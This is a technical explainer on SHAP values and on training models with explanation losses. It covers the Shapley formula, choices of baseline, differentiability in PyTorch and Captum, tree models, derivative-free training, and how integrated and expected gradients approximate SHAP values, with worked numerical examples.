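# Differentiable SHAP and training models on their explanations

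## What are SHAP values, and what does it mean to train on them?

SHAP values are numbers that divide one output of a machine-learning model among the features of its input. Suppose a model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 30 percent, and the average applicant's at 20. The SHAP values might split the extra ten percentage points into twelve for a low income, one for a short credit history and minus three for a steady job. Lundberg and Lee (2017) coined the name, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They built the method on a rule for sharing credit that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

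Most people compute SHAP values after a model is trained, to see what it relies on. But the values depend on the model's parameters, so training can change them too. A developer can add a term to the training loss that penalizes unwanted SHAP values, which pushes the model towards both good predictions and acceptable SHAP values.

Explanations can expose misleading rules that a model has learned from its data, and training on explanations is an attempt to remove them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recalls a model meant to prioritise care for pneumonia patients, which learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of readmission to hospital. Patients with asthma are in fact in more danger, but those in the data had better outcomes because they had received better care from the start.

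### Sharing out a prediction

SHAP is one kind of feature attribution, a vector containing each input feature's contribution to one output of the model. Suppose a linear model of house prices adds 2,000 euros per square metre. Size then contributes 200,000 euros to the predicted price of a 100-square-metre flat when the flat is compared with one of zero square metres, but only 20,000 when it is compared with an average flat of 90 square metres. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out this implicit comparison, which is also part of every version of SHAP.

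A neural network has no single coefficient per feature to read off, so it needs a more general rule. Chen and colleagues explain Shapley's with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find what employee *i* deserves, take every group *S* of the other employees, work out how much the profit rises when *i* joins *S*, and average these rises with suitable weights. For a model, the features are the employees and the output is the profit:

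$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the weight, which equals the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the model's output from adding feature $i$ when features are added in random order. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set containing one of the other two features, and 1/3 for the set containing both.

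Lundberg and Lee proved that this formula is the only additive attribution with all three of the following properties. The attributions sum to the model's output minus its output with no features present, which much of the literature calls completeness. A missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every group, its attribution does not fall, which is reassuring for training because the model changes at every step. However, all three properties hold relative to a given $v$, and the proof does not determine what $v$ should be.

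### What happens to an absent feature

An ordinary network needs a value for every input, so defining $v(S)$ requires deciding what to put in place of the features outside $S$. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calls this definition a central question in using SHAP values.

One option is a baseline, a single reference input $b$ whose values stand in for the absent features. The model then runs on a hybrid, with the features in $S$ taken from the real input $x$ and the rest from $b$. Take a model with two features and two trainable parameters, $a$ and $c$:

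$$f(x) = a\,x_1 + c\,x_1 x_2^2$$

Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). There are four possible groups of present features:

| Features present | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | a |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | (1, 1) | a + c |

With two features, both weights are 1/2. Adding $x_1$ to nothing raises the output by $a$, and adding it to $x_2$ raises the output by $a + c$. Adding $x_2$ to nothing changes nothing, and adding it to $x_1$ raises the output by $c$. So

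$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 (a + c) = a + \tfrac{c}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 c = \tfrac{c}{2}.$$

The two SHAP values add up to $a + c$, as completeness requires. The first feature gets all of its own term. The second term needs both features present, so SHAP splits it equally between them. The square on $x_2$ makes no difference because the calculation only sets $x_2$ to 0 or 1, which squaring leaves unchanged.

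Zero was a natural baseline in that example, but real data seldom has one. Chen and colleagues take a linear model of height, weight and gender with an all-zeros baseline. If the data codes male as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of zero. If male is coded as 1 instead, and the model makes exactly the same predictions, the attribution becomes −10. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) note in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* that black pixels in an image can never show up as important when the baseline is black. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) also criticizes fixed replacement values because a hybrid of two inputs may resemble nothing in the real world.

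The usual remedy is background data, a set $B$ of inputs, often a sample of the training set, from which many baselines come:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. *Verified SHAP* treats this "marginal" value function as the standard one. The result is the same as computing SHAP values for each baseline separately and averaging them. Suppose the background data for the small model holds two rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first row gives the attributions above. The second is identical to the input, so it gives zero for both features. The averages are $a/2 + c/4$ for $x_1$ and $c/4$ for $x_2$.

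Drawing the absent features this way ignores any connection between them and the present ones. They can instead be drawn conditionally, using only values that fit with what is present. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values this way, then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical. The choice can change the values a lot, as the two background rows show. In those rows $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so knowing that either one is 1 reveals the other, and $v$ goes from $(a+c)/2$ to $a + c$ as soon as one feature is present. Each feature therefore gets $(a+c)/4$. If $c$ is zero, the model doesn't use $x_2$ at all, yet $x_2$ still gets $a/4$.

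Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that had no access to body mass index. Conditional SHAP values still gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. This may be useful to someone checking whether a model relies on a protected trait through correlated features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) likewise faults baseline and marginal values for emphasising the algebra of the model too much relative to the statistics of the data. But conditional values are much harder to estimate, because few rows in a dataset match an exact value, such as a height of 5.879 feet, leaving few to average over.

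The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values changes what training penalises. In the small model, a penalty on the marginal SHAP value of $x_2$ affects only $c$, but a penalty on the conditional value also affects $a$, even when the model doesn't use $x_2$. With the conditional penalty, a developer who wants the model to ignore one feature also trains it to ignore everything correlated with that feature.

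SHAP values are also slow to compute exactly, because the formula runs over every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values for any kind of model, using only the model's outputs on a sample of those subsets. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees and tree ensembles to calculate them quickly. Its results are exact when the values for absent features come from background data. DeepSHAP gives quick but biased estimates for deep neural networks by passing contributions backwards through the layers.

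### Attributions in the training loss

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise a task loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Erion and colleagues write the combined objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\, \Omega\bigl(\Phi(\theta, X)\bigr)$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the correct answers and $\Phi(\theta, X)$ the attributions of every feature for every input. $\Omega$ is the explanation loss, which turns all those attributions into one number to keep small. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much that number counts against accuracy, and its scale depends entirely on the units of the two terms: Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, and other work has gone as high as a million.

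In the small model, suppose the correct answer for the input (1, 1) is 2. Any $a$ and $c$ that add up to 2 fit it perfectly, so $a = 2, c = 0$ and $a = 0, c = 2$ have the same task loss on this example. If we add $\Omega = \phi_2^2 = c^2/4$, only the first has a combined loss of zero. In a real problem, more data would narrow the choice, but often not to one model. Ross and colleagues observe that classifiers with quite different decision rules can frequently reach high accuracy on the same dataset.

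Researchers have designed $\Omega$ for several purposes. Ross and colleagues wanted models to ignore marked features. An annotator supplies a grid of zeros and ones, with a one wherever a feature should not matter for a given example, and $\Omega$ sums the squared attributions at those places. It does not penalize the other features' attributions, since nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

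Other work does set targets for attributions. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, describe a toxic-comment classifier that gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. Their $\Omega$ is the squared distance between a word's attribution and a target chosen by hand, which they set to 0 for words that name an identity. In a separate experiment with scarce training data, they set the target to 1 for a list of known toxic words so that the classifier would rely on them. For images, the target is typically a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, use this kind of objective and warn that a model may learn to match the human outline while still relying on a shortcut elsewhere in the picture.

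$\Omega$ can also penalize departures from a general pattern in the attributions, which requires no annotations. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) writes such terms separately in the objective from the comparison with human explanations. For images, Erion and colleagues encouraged smoothness by penalizing the sum of the differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, and they applied the same idea to genes that work together. For medical records, they encouraged sparsity, with most of the total attribution on a few features. Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, measures sparsity by entropy, which is low when a few features have most of the attribution. In the small model with $a = c = 1$, the SHAP values are 1.5 and 0.5, or shares of 75 and 25 percent, and the entropy is about 0.56. With $a = 2$ and $c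 = 0$, the entropy is zero. Saadallah's second penalty encourages similar SHAP values across different inputs.

A model can also be trained so that explainers, the methods that produce attributions, agree about its predictions. Two explainers can rank the features of the same prediction quite differently, and 84 percent of the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) had run into this in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) builds an explanation loss from the correlation between two explainers' attributions. The loss trains the model to bring the two into agreement, so no one has to specify which features should matter.

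Of these works, only Saadallah's uses attributions from a standard SHAP algorithm, TreeSHAP. Ross and colleagues, Liu and Avci, and Schwarzschild and colleagues used other attributions based on gradients, and Erion and colleagues used expected gradients, a close relative of SHAP. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) has a different aim. It trains a second network to output an existing model's SHAP values quickly, without changing that model.

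### Input gradients and parameter gradients

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each small batch of training examples, the computer calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Backpropagation calculates all these rates of change in a single backward pass, even for millions of parameters. It starts from the loss and works back through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one.

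The same backward pass can continue past the first layer to the input, so it is easy to confuse two gradients. The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input. It has one entry per feature and describes how the prediction would change if the input changed slightly and the model stayed the same. For the small model at (1, 1), the entries are $a + c$ for $x_1$ and $2c$ for $x_2$. Ross and colleagues used such gradients as their attributions.

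A parameter gradient is the derivative of some quantity with respect to the trainable parameters, with the input held fixed. Gradient descent uses this gradient to choose the direction of its step. The quantity can be the model's output, whose derivatives at (1, 1) are 1 for $a$ and 1 for $c$. It can also be an attribution, such as $\phi_1 = a + c/2$ or $\phi_2 = c/2$. Raising $a$ raises $\phi_1$ by the same amount and doesn't change $\phi_2$, while raising $c$ raises both attributions by half the increase in $c$.

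## Why must the explanation be differentiable in the model's parameters?

Gradient descent can only act on a loss that has a parameter gradient. The explanation loss $\Omega$ is a function of the attributions, and the attributions are functions of the parameters, so the chain rule gives its gradient as a sum of products:

$$\frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial \phi_i^{\ell}}\;\frac{\partial \phi_i^{\ell}}{\partial \theta_k}$$

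Here $\phi_i^{\ell}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for example $\ell$, and $\theta_k$ is one parameter. Erion and colleagues allow $\Omega$ to be any differentiable function of the attributions, so $\partial\Omega/\partial\phi$ exists. Whether $\partial\phi/\partial\theta$ exists depends on the model, the attribution method and the software. If either derivative is missing or zero, the explanation loss has no effect on the parameter updates, even though the training program can still print its value at every step.

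One training step on the small model from the previous section shows both derivatives at work. The model is $f(x) = a\,x_1 + c\,x_1x_2^2$, and at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $\phi_1 = a + c/2$. Start from $a = 0$ and $c = 1$, and suppose we want the model to rely less on $x_1$, so we set $\Omega = \phi_1^2$. The attribution is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25. The penalty's derivative in the attribution is $2\phi_1 = 1$. The attribution's derivatives in the parameters are 1 for $a$ and 1/2 for $c$. Multiplying gives a gradient of (1, 0.5), and a step of size 0.1 against it gives

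$$a = 0 - 0.1 \times 1 = -0.1, \qquad c = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95, \qquad \phi_1 = -0.1 + 0.475 = 0.375.$$

The penalty has fallen to about 0.14, and the model's output at (1, 1) has fallen from 1 to 0.85. If the correct answer was 1, the squared error has risen from zero to 0.0225, and at the next step the task loss will push both parameters back up while the penalty pushes them down.

Some choices of $\Omega$ cause problems even if the SHAP values themselves are differentiable. A common summary of a feature's importance is its mean absolute SHAP value. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that this quantity is not differentiable when some SHAP values are exactly zero, which happens whenever a feature is irrelevant to some of the population. The absolute value causes this problem, which complicates the paper's statistical theory, so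 the paper uses a smoother function instead. The problem is only minor for training, because the slope is well defined on either side of zero. Ranks are worse, because a small change in the attributions usually leaves them unchanged, making the derivative zero.

### Attributions that act as constants

A more common failure is in the software. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, records the operations that lead from the parameters to the loss in a computation graph, which backpropagation follows backwards. If a number enters the loss from outside this graph, backpropagation treats it as a constant, regardless of how it was calculated.

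Explanation libraries often return attributions that are detached from the model's computation graph. For example, GradientExplainer in the SHAP package accepts a PyTorch model and PyTorch inputs but returns NumPy arrays. Although the package computes these SHAP estimates from gradients, the developer cannot backpropagate through them to the model's parameters.

An explanation computed entirely in PyTorch may still not be differentiable in the model's parameters. PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad* computes input gradients, but by default it does not record how it computed them. The developer has to set its create_graph option to true to differentiate the input gradient again (double backpropagation). Lightrun's *running backward on a loss function which contain explanation* copies an exchange in which a user of Captum, an attribution library built on PyTorch, found that its attributions did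 not require gradients even though the input did. As a workaround, a maintainer suggested in April 2021 overriding Captum's gradient function with a near-identical one that sets create_graph to true.

The developer may get an error. Another Captum user reported on GitHub that they had tried to differentiate a loss based on where in an image the attributions were centred, and PyTorch stopped with a message that a tensor seemed not to have been used in the graph. But a developer who adds the disconnected penalty to the task loss may see no error, because the sum is still connected to the parameters through the task loss. In the small model, the program would compute the penalty as 0.25 and add it to the loss. The derivative of that constant with respect to $a$ is zero, so training would continue as if the penalty weren't there.

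The printed penalty may fall even when it contributes no gradient, because the task loss changes the parameters and the attributions change with them. A falling curve is therefore not evidence that the penalty works. A safer test is to backpropagate from the penalty alone and check the parameter gradients, or to train twice from the same random seed with very different values of $\lambda$. If the two runs end with identical parameters, no gradient from the penalty is reaching them.

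### Exact SHAP values do have a derivative

Schwarzschild and colleagues needed differentiable explainers for their agreement loss, so they trained with two gradient-based methods and kept SHAP for evaluation, along with LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. It would be easy to conclude from choices like this that SHAP is not differentiable, but that is wrong. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of values $v(S)$, with weights that depend only on the size of each subset and the total number of features, not on the model's parameters. The derivative passes straight through the sum:

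$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left(\frac{\partial v(S \cup \{i\})}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial v(S)}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

With a fixed baseline, each $v(S)$ is the model's output on a hybrid input. An exact SHAP value is therefore differentiable in the parameters wherever the model's outputs on those hybrids are. Computing its gradient requires only ordinary backpropagation through each output, not input gradients.

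KernelSHAP's estimates are also differentiable in the model's parameters, even though they come from fitting a regression. *VisFIS* (2022), a method for training models that answer questions about images, uses the regression's closed-form solution, which multiplies the model's outputs by a matrix built from the sampled feature subsets and their weights. The matrix does not depend on the model's parameters, and the outputs are differentiable in them, so the estimated SHAP values are too.

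Exact SHAP values take too much computation to use in training when a model has many features. With 7 features there are 128 subsets, so a batch of 64 examples needs 8,192 model outputs for one baseline, which is practical for a small network. With 30 features, a single example needs about 1.07 billion. Averaging over 100 background rows multiplies either number by 100, and the computer must also store or recompute the intermediate results of each output for the backward pass. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, also give exponential running time as the reason ordinary Shapley explanations aren't used in training. They designed a network that produces Shapley values as part of its normal calculation.

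### Tree models

The missing derivative is a real obstacle for decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to each example, such as whether income is above 30,000, and outputs the value stored at the leaf the example reaches. Raising the threshold to 30,001 changes nothing unless someone's income falls between the two values. The derivative of the output with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The choice of which feature to test has no derivative either, because it is discrete.

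SHAP values for a tree have the same problems because they are weighted sums of its outputs. Only the leaf values can change smoothly. Each SHAP value is a linear function of the leaf values when the tests are held fixed. Gradient descent could therefore shrink a feature's effect but not replace a test on one feature with a test on another.

Trees can still be trained by gradient descent. *GRANDE* (2023) and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) use a straight-through operator, which keeps the hard yes-or-no tests when calculating predictions but calculates gradients as if the test results had not been rounded to yes or no. This lets all of a tree's parameters be learned together. In principle, an explanation loss could use the same method, though with a substitute for the true gradient.

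Most tree ensembles are trained differently. The LightGBM library, for example, adds one tree at a time to correct the errors of the trees before it. Users can supply their own loss, but they must also supply its first and second derivatives with respect to each prediction. A SHAP penalty has no such derivatives, because the predictions do not determine the SHAP values. In the small model, $a = 2, c = 0$ and $a = 0, c = 2$ both predict 2 at (1, 1), but the SHAP value of $x_2$ is 0 with the first setting and 1 with the second.

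This makes it hard to assess the SHAP-guided LightGBM that Saadallah proposed in July 2025. After each new tree, the procedure adds penalties on SHAP entropy and instability to the task loss, then updates the parameters to minimise the total. Saadallah does not explain how the update works, and gives neither a derivative of the penalties nor a rule for changing splits or leaves in response to them. Saadallah reports results on five regression and five classification datasets.

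| Measure | LightGBM | SHAP-guided LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: error (RMSE, lower is better) | 11.78 | 11.45 |
| Regression: SHAP entropy | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Regression: stability (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Classification: F1 score (higher is better) | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| Classification: SHAP entropy | 1.83 | 1.65 |
| Classification: stability (higher is better) | 0.865 | 0.860 |

 

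Entropy fell and accuracy did not get worse, but the cause is unclear. The regression targets range from house values to sound pressure, so a pooled RMSE mostly reflects whichever dataset has the largest numbers. Saadallah gives no spread across repeated runs. Stability fell slightly in both groups, even though one of the penalties is meant to improve it. Saadallah also describes choosing the penalty weights by grid or random search. Trying many settings and keeping the best could produce differences this small without any gradient from the penalties.

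### Training without the derivative

Search of that kind can train a model on its explanations when the derivative is unavailable. It needs only the value of the explanation loss, so it works with any explainer, including one outside the computation graph. However, it has to evaluate that loss many times.

The simplest version is finite differences, which changes one parameter slightly, recomputes the loss and divides the change in loss by the change in the parameter. In the small model at $a = 0, c = 1$, raising $a$ by 0.01 raises the penalty from 0.25 to 0.2601, so the estimated derivative is 1.01. Doing the same to $c$ gives 0.5025. Both estimates are close to the true values of 1 and 0.5. But each parameter has to be changed separately, so a network with a million parameters needs a million extra loss evaluations per step, each with a fresh set of SHAP values, whereas backpropagation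 needs a single backward pass.

Sampling SHAP values adds noise to the penalty. If each evaluation can be off by 0.001, nudging a parameter by 0.01 can put the estimated derivative off by 0.2. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) shows that a larger nudge reduces this error but increases the error from curvature. Reusing the same random subsets for both evaluations also reduces the error from noise. Estimating derivatives this way doesn't work for a tree's thresholds, because a tiny nudge to a threshold usually changes nothing.

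Evolution strategies change all the parameters at once. They draw $N$ random perturbations $\epsilon_i$, scale them by $\sigma$, and measure the reward $R_i$ of each perturbed model, which here would be minus the combined loss. The estimated gradient is the reward-weighted average

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

This is a score-function estimator, which weights random draws by their reward instead of differentiating the reward. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the estimator's average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the reward. The smoothing can give even a tree's threshold a useful slope, if the perturbations are large enough to move some examples across it.

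In theory, estimating the gradient from random directions saves nothing over finite differences. Berahas and colleagues note that a single random direction needs only two evaluations, but for $n$ parameters the steps must be about $n$ times smaller, so training takes about $n$ times as many. Averaging more directions gives an accurate gradient only when their number grows in proportion to $n$. To guarantee an error of at most half the gradient's length with 90 percent probability, their bound requires more than 1,400 directions per parameter. Fewer may be enough, but finite differences need only one per parameter.

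Recent results on language models are far more encouraging. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with billions of parameters using only 30 perturbations per step, compared with 10,000 or more in earlier work on much smaller models. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 10 to 60.5 percent accuracy, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5 percent. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) helps reconcile this with the theory. The parameters move 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in a useful one, so the gradient estimate is indeed very poor. The model still improves as long as the irrelevant movement is small enough that the curvature of the loss has little effect.

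It is unclear how far this carries over to explanation losses. Ba and colleagues found that larger pretrained models need fewer perturbations, so a small network trained from scratch may need more. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that a smooth reward can work with a single perturbation, while right-or-wrong rewards often need about 30. They attribute the gap largely to reward design and normalisation. A squared attribution is smooth, so it may also need few perturbations, but these experiments rewarded performance on language tasks, not attributions.

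Compute also grows with the number of perturbations, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out that a naive implementation copies all the parameters for each one. With 7 features, 30 perturbations and exact SHAP values, each example needs 3,840 model outputs per step. Differentiating the SHAP values directly needs 128 outputs and a backward pass through them. So for a neural network, evolution strategies make sense mainly when the developer cannot backpropagate through the model or lacks the memory to do so.

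The last option is to train many models as usual and keep one with good explanations. This can work because equally accurate models often rely on different features. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a text dataset, varying only the initial parameters. They kept the models within 5 percent of the best accuracy, which was nearly all of them on every dataset but one. These models gave almost indistinguishable outputs, but their attributions varied widely in most cases.

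Choosing among models requires a full training run for each candidate. More parameters increase the compute each run needs but don't directly increase the number of runs. That number grows as the desired explanations become rarer. If one model in ten meets a requirement, finding one takes ten runs on average, but finding a model that meets three independent requirements of that kind would take a thousand.

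The explanations must also be accurate enough to compare. Müller and colleagues computed KernelSHAP values repeatedly for the same predictions on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. With 25 sampled subsets, Captum's default, the results differed by tens of thousands on average, probably because a regression with fewer samples than features has no unique solution. With 50, the average difference was about 0.45. Even accurate explanations don't help if the training data favor a shortcut so strongly that every candidate model learns it, because selection can only pick from the models that ordinary training produces.

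## How do gradients approximate SHAP values?

Gradient-based methods need less computation than exact SHAP values because they don't run the model on subsets of features. They pick a few points between the baseline and the input, and a single backward pass at each point gives the slope of the output with respect to every feature. Averaging these slopes gives attributions that add up correctly. These attributions equal SHAP values for some models and only approximate them for others.

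### Integrated gradients

The simplest way to turn slopes into attributions is to multiply each feature's slope at the input by the feature's distance from the baseline. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, show why this fails with the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The slopes at the final values give attributions of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. The total is too high because each slope was lower earlier on, when the other two quantities were smaller.

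Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced for neural networks in 2017, solves this by averaging the slopes along the whole way from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$. Let $g(\alpha) = f(b + \alpha(x-b))$ be the model's output a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along a straight line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in the output is the integral of $g'(\alpha)$. The chain rule then splits that integral into one term per feature:

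$$f(x) - f(b) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_i \underbrace{(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha}_{\mathrm{IG}_i}$$

Each term $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the attribution of one feature. Completeness holds because the terms came from splitting the total change. For the firm, the attributions are about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, which add up to 86. The derivation requires an output that changes without jumps along the line, so it applies to ordinary neural networks but not to decision trees.

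Now take the small model from the earlier sections, $f(x) = a\,x_1 + c\,x_1x_2^2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope there is $a + c\alpha^2$ in $x_1$ and $2c\alpha^2$ in $x_2$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = a + \frac{c}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{2c}{3}.$$

These add up to $a + c$, as do the SHAP values $a + c/2$ and $c/2$. But integrated gradients assigns two thirds of the second term to $x_2$, while SHAP assigns it half.

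### Switching features on together

SHAP switches features on one at a time. With two features, it moves along the edges of a rectangle, either across then up or up then across. Integrated gradients moves all the features together, along the diagonal.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) connects Shapley values to integrated gradients by splitting each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treating every step as a separate player in the Shapley game. Taking all the steps in a random order traces a staircase from the baseline to the input. As $m$ grows, the staircases concentrate near the straight line between those two points, because the features have usually advanced about equally far at any stage. If the model is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps approaches that feature's integrated gradient.

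The small model shows how this happens. When any given step of $x_1$ comes up, the number of $x_2$ steps already taken is equally likely to be 0, 1 or any other number up to $m$. The average of $x_2^2$ at that moment is $(2m+1)/(6m)$, and this is also the fraction of the second term that $x_1$ receives:

| Steps per feature (m) | Fraction of the second term that goes to x₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 (SHAP) | 0.500 |
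| 2 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.335 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 0.333 |

The limit is called the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley defined in 1974 for games with infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) question how well this setting fits a model with a limited number of features, any of which may have a large effect.

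### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients depends heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the product $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, $x_2$ gets the full attribution of 1, because $x_1$ is the same in the baseline and the input.

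Erion and colleagues therefore average integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int p_D(b)\left[(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha\right]db$$

Calculating this directly would take a separate integral along the line for every baseline. But the integral over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is also the average over an $\alpha$ drawn uniformly at random, so the two averages merge into one:

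$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{b \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\right]$$

Random sampling can estimate this expectation, with a new baseline and a new $\alpha$ for each draw. Erion and colleagues contrast this with the 20 to 300 gradient evaluations recommended for integrated gradients with one baseline. The exact expected gradients sum to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baselines.

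For one input $x$ and $n$ draws, the algorithm is:

1. Set a running total for each feature to zero.
2. Draw a baseline $b$ at random from the background data.
3. Draw $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
4. Calculate the blended input $z = b + \alpha(x - b)$.
5. Run the model on $z$ and backpropagate from the output to $z$, which gives the slope in every feature.
6. Multiply each slope by $x_i - b_i$ and add the result to that feature's total.
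7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are $n$ draws, then divide every total by $n$.

In the small model with $a = c = 1$ and (0, 0) as the only baseline, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives a blended input of (0.5, 0.5) and slopes of 1.25 and 0.5. The slopes add up to 1.75, although the output changes by 2. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, they add up to 3.43. Completeness therefore holds only for the long-run average over draws. For $x_2$, whose exact value is 0.667, the standard error is about 0.27 with 5 draws and 0.04 with 200. Training can use far fewer draws than a reliable explanation of one prediction needs, because the errors partly average out over many examples and steps.

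### What the software calculates

The name GradientSHAP usually refers to this algorithm. The SHAP package implements it as GradientExplainer, and Captum as GradientShap. By default, the SHAP package uses 200 draws and Captum uses 5, so Captum's default estimates are much noisier.

Both libraries can also add Gaussian noise to the input. Captum's documentation describes the noise as part of the method, but its default standard deviation is zero, as is the default for local_smoothing, the corresponding setting in the SHAP package.

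In Captum's code, the noisy input replaces $x$ both in the blend and in the difference from the baseline. The result is an average of the attributions for inputs around $x$, and its total can differ from the total for $x$ itself. In the small model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each feature changes the expected total from $a + c$ to $a + 1.25c$, because it raises the average of $x_2^2$ from 1 to 1.25.

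Captum can also return, for each draw, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output. If the average gap is far from zero, there are too few draws. But a gap near zero doesn't mean the attributions are close to SHAP values, since exact integrated gradients always sum to the change in output.

### When the values equal SHAP values

Captum's *attribution algorithms* states that GradientSHAP approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between the baseline and the input. The gradient-based values can equal SHAP values under weaker conditions.

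Sun and Sundararajan proved that integrated gradients and SHAP with a fixed baseline agree for every input and every choice of that baseline if and only if the model is the sum of an additive function and a multilinear function. An additive function is a sum of functions of one feature each, as in $x_1^2 + \sin x_2$. A multilinear function is a polynomial in which each feature appears at most to the first power in every term, as in $3x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$.

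In the additive part, changing one feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so it makes no difference whether the features change together or one at a time.

For the multilinear part, we can write each feature as $b_i + u_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $u_i$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Expanding gives a constant plus terms such as $k\,u_1u_2u_3$. With SHAP, this term stays at zero until the last of its three features switches on. Each feature is equally likely to be last, so each gets $k/3$. With integrated gradients, every $u_i$ equals $\alpha$ along the diagonal, so the slope in $u_1$ is $k\alpha^2$, which also integrates to $k/3$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The same argument works for a term with any number of features. The spending example is multilinear, so 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1 are also its SHAP values.

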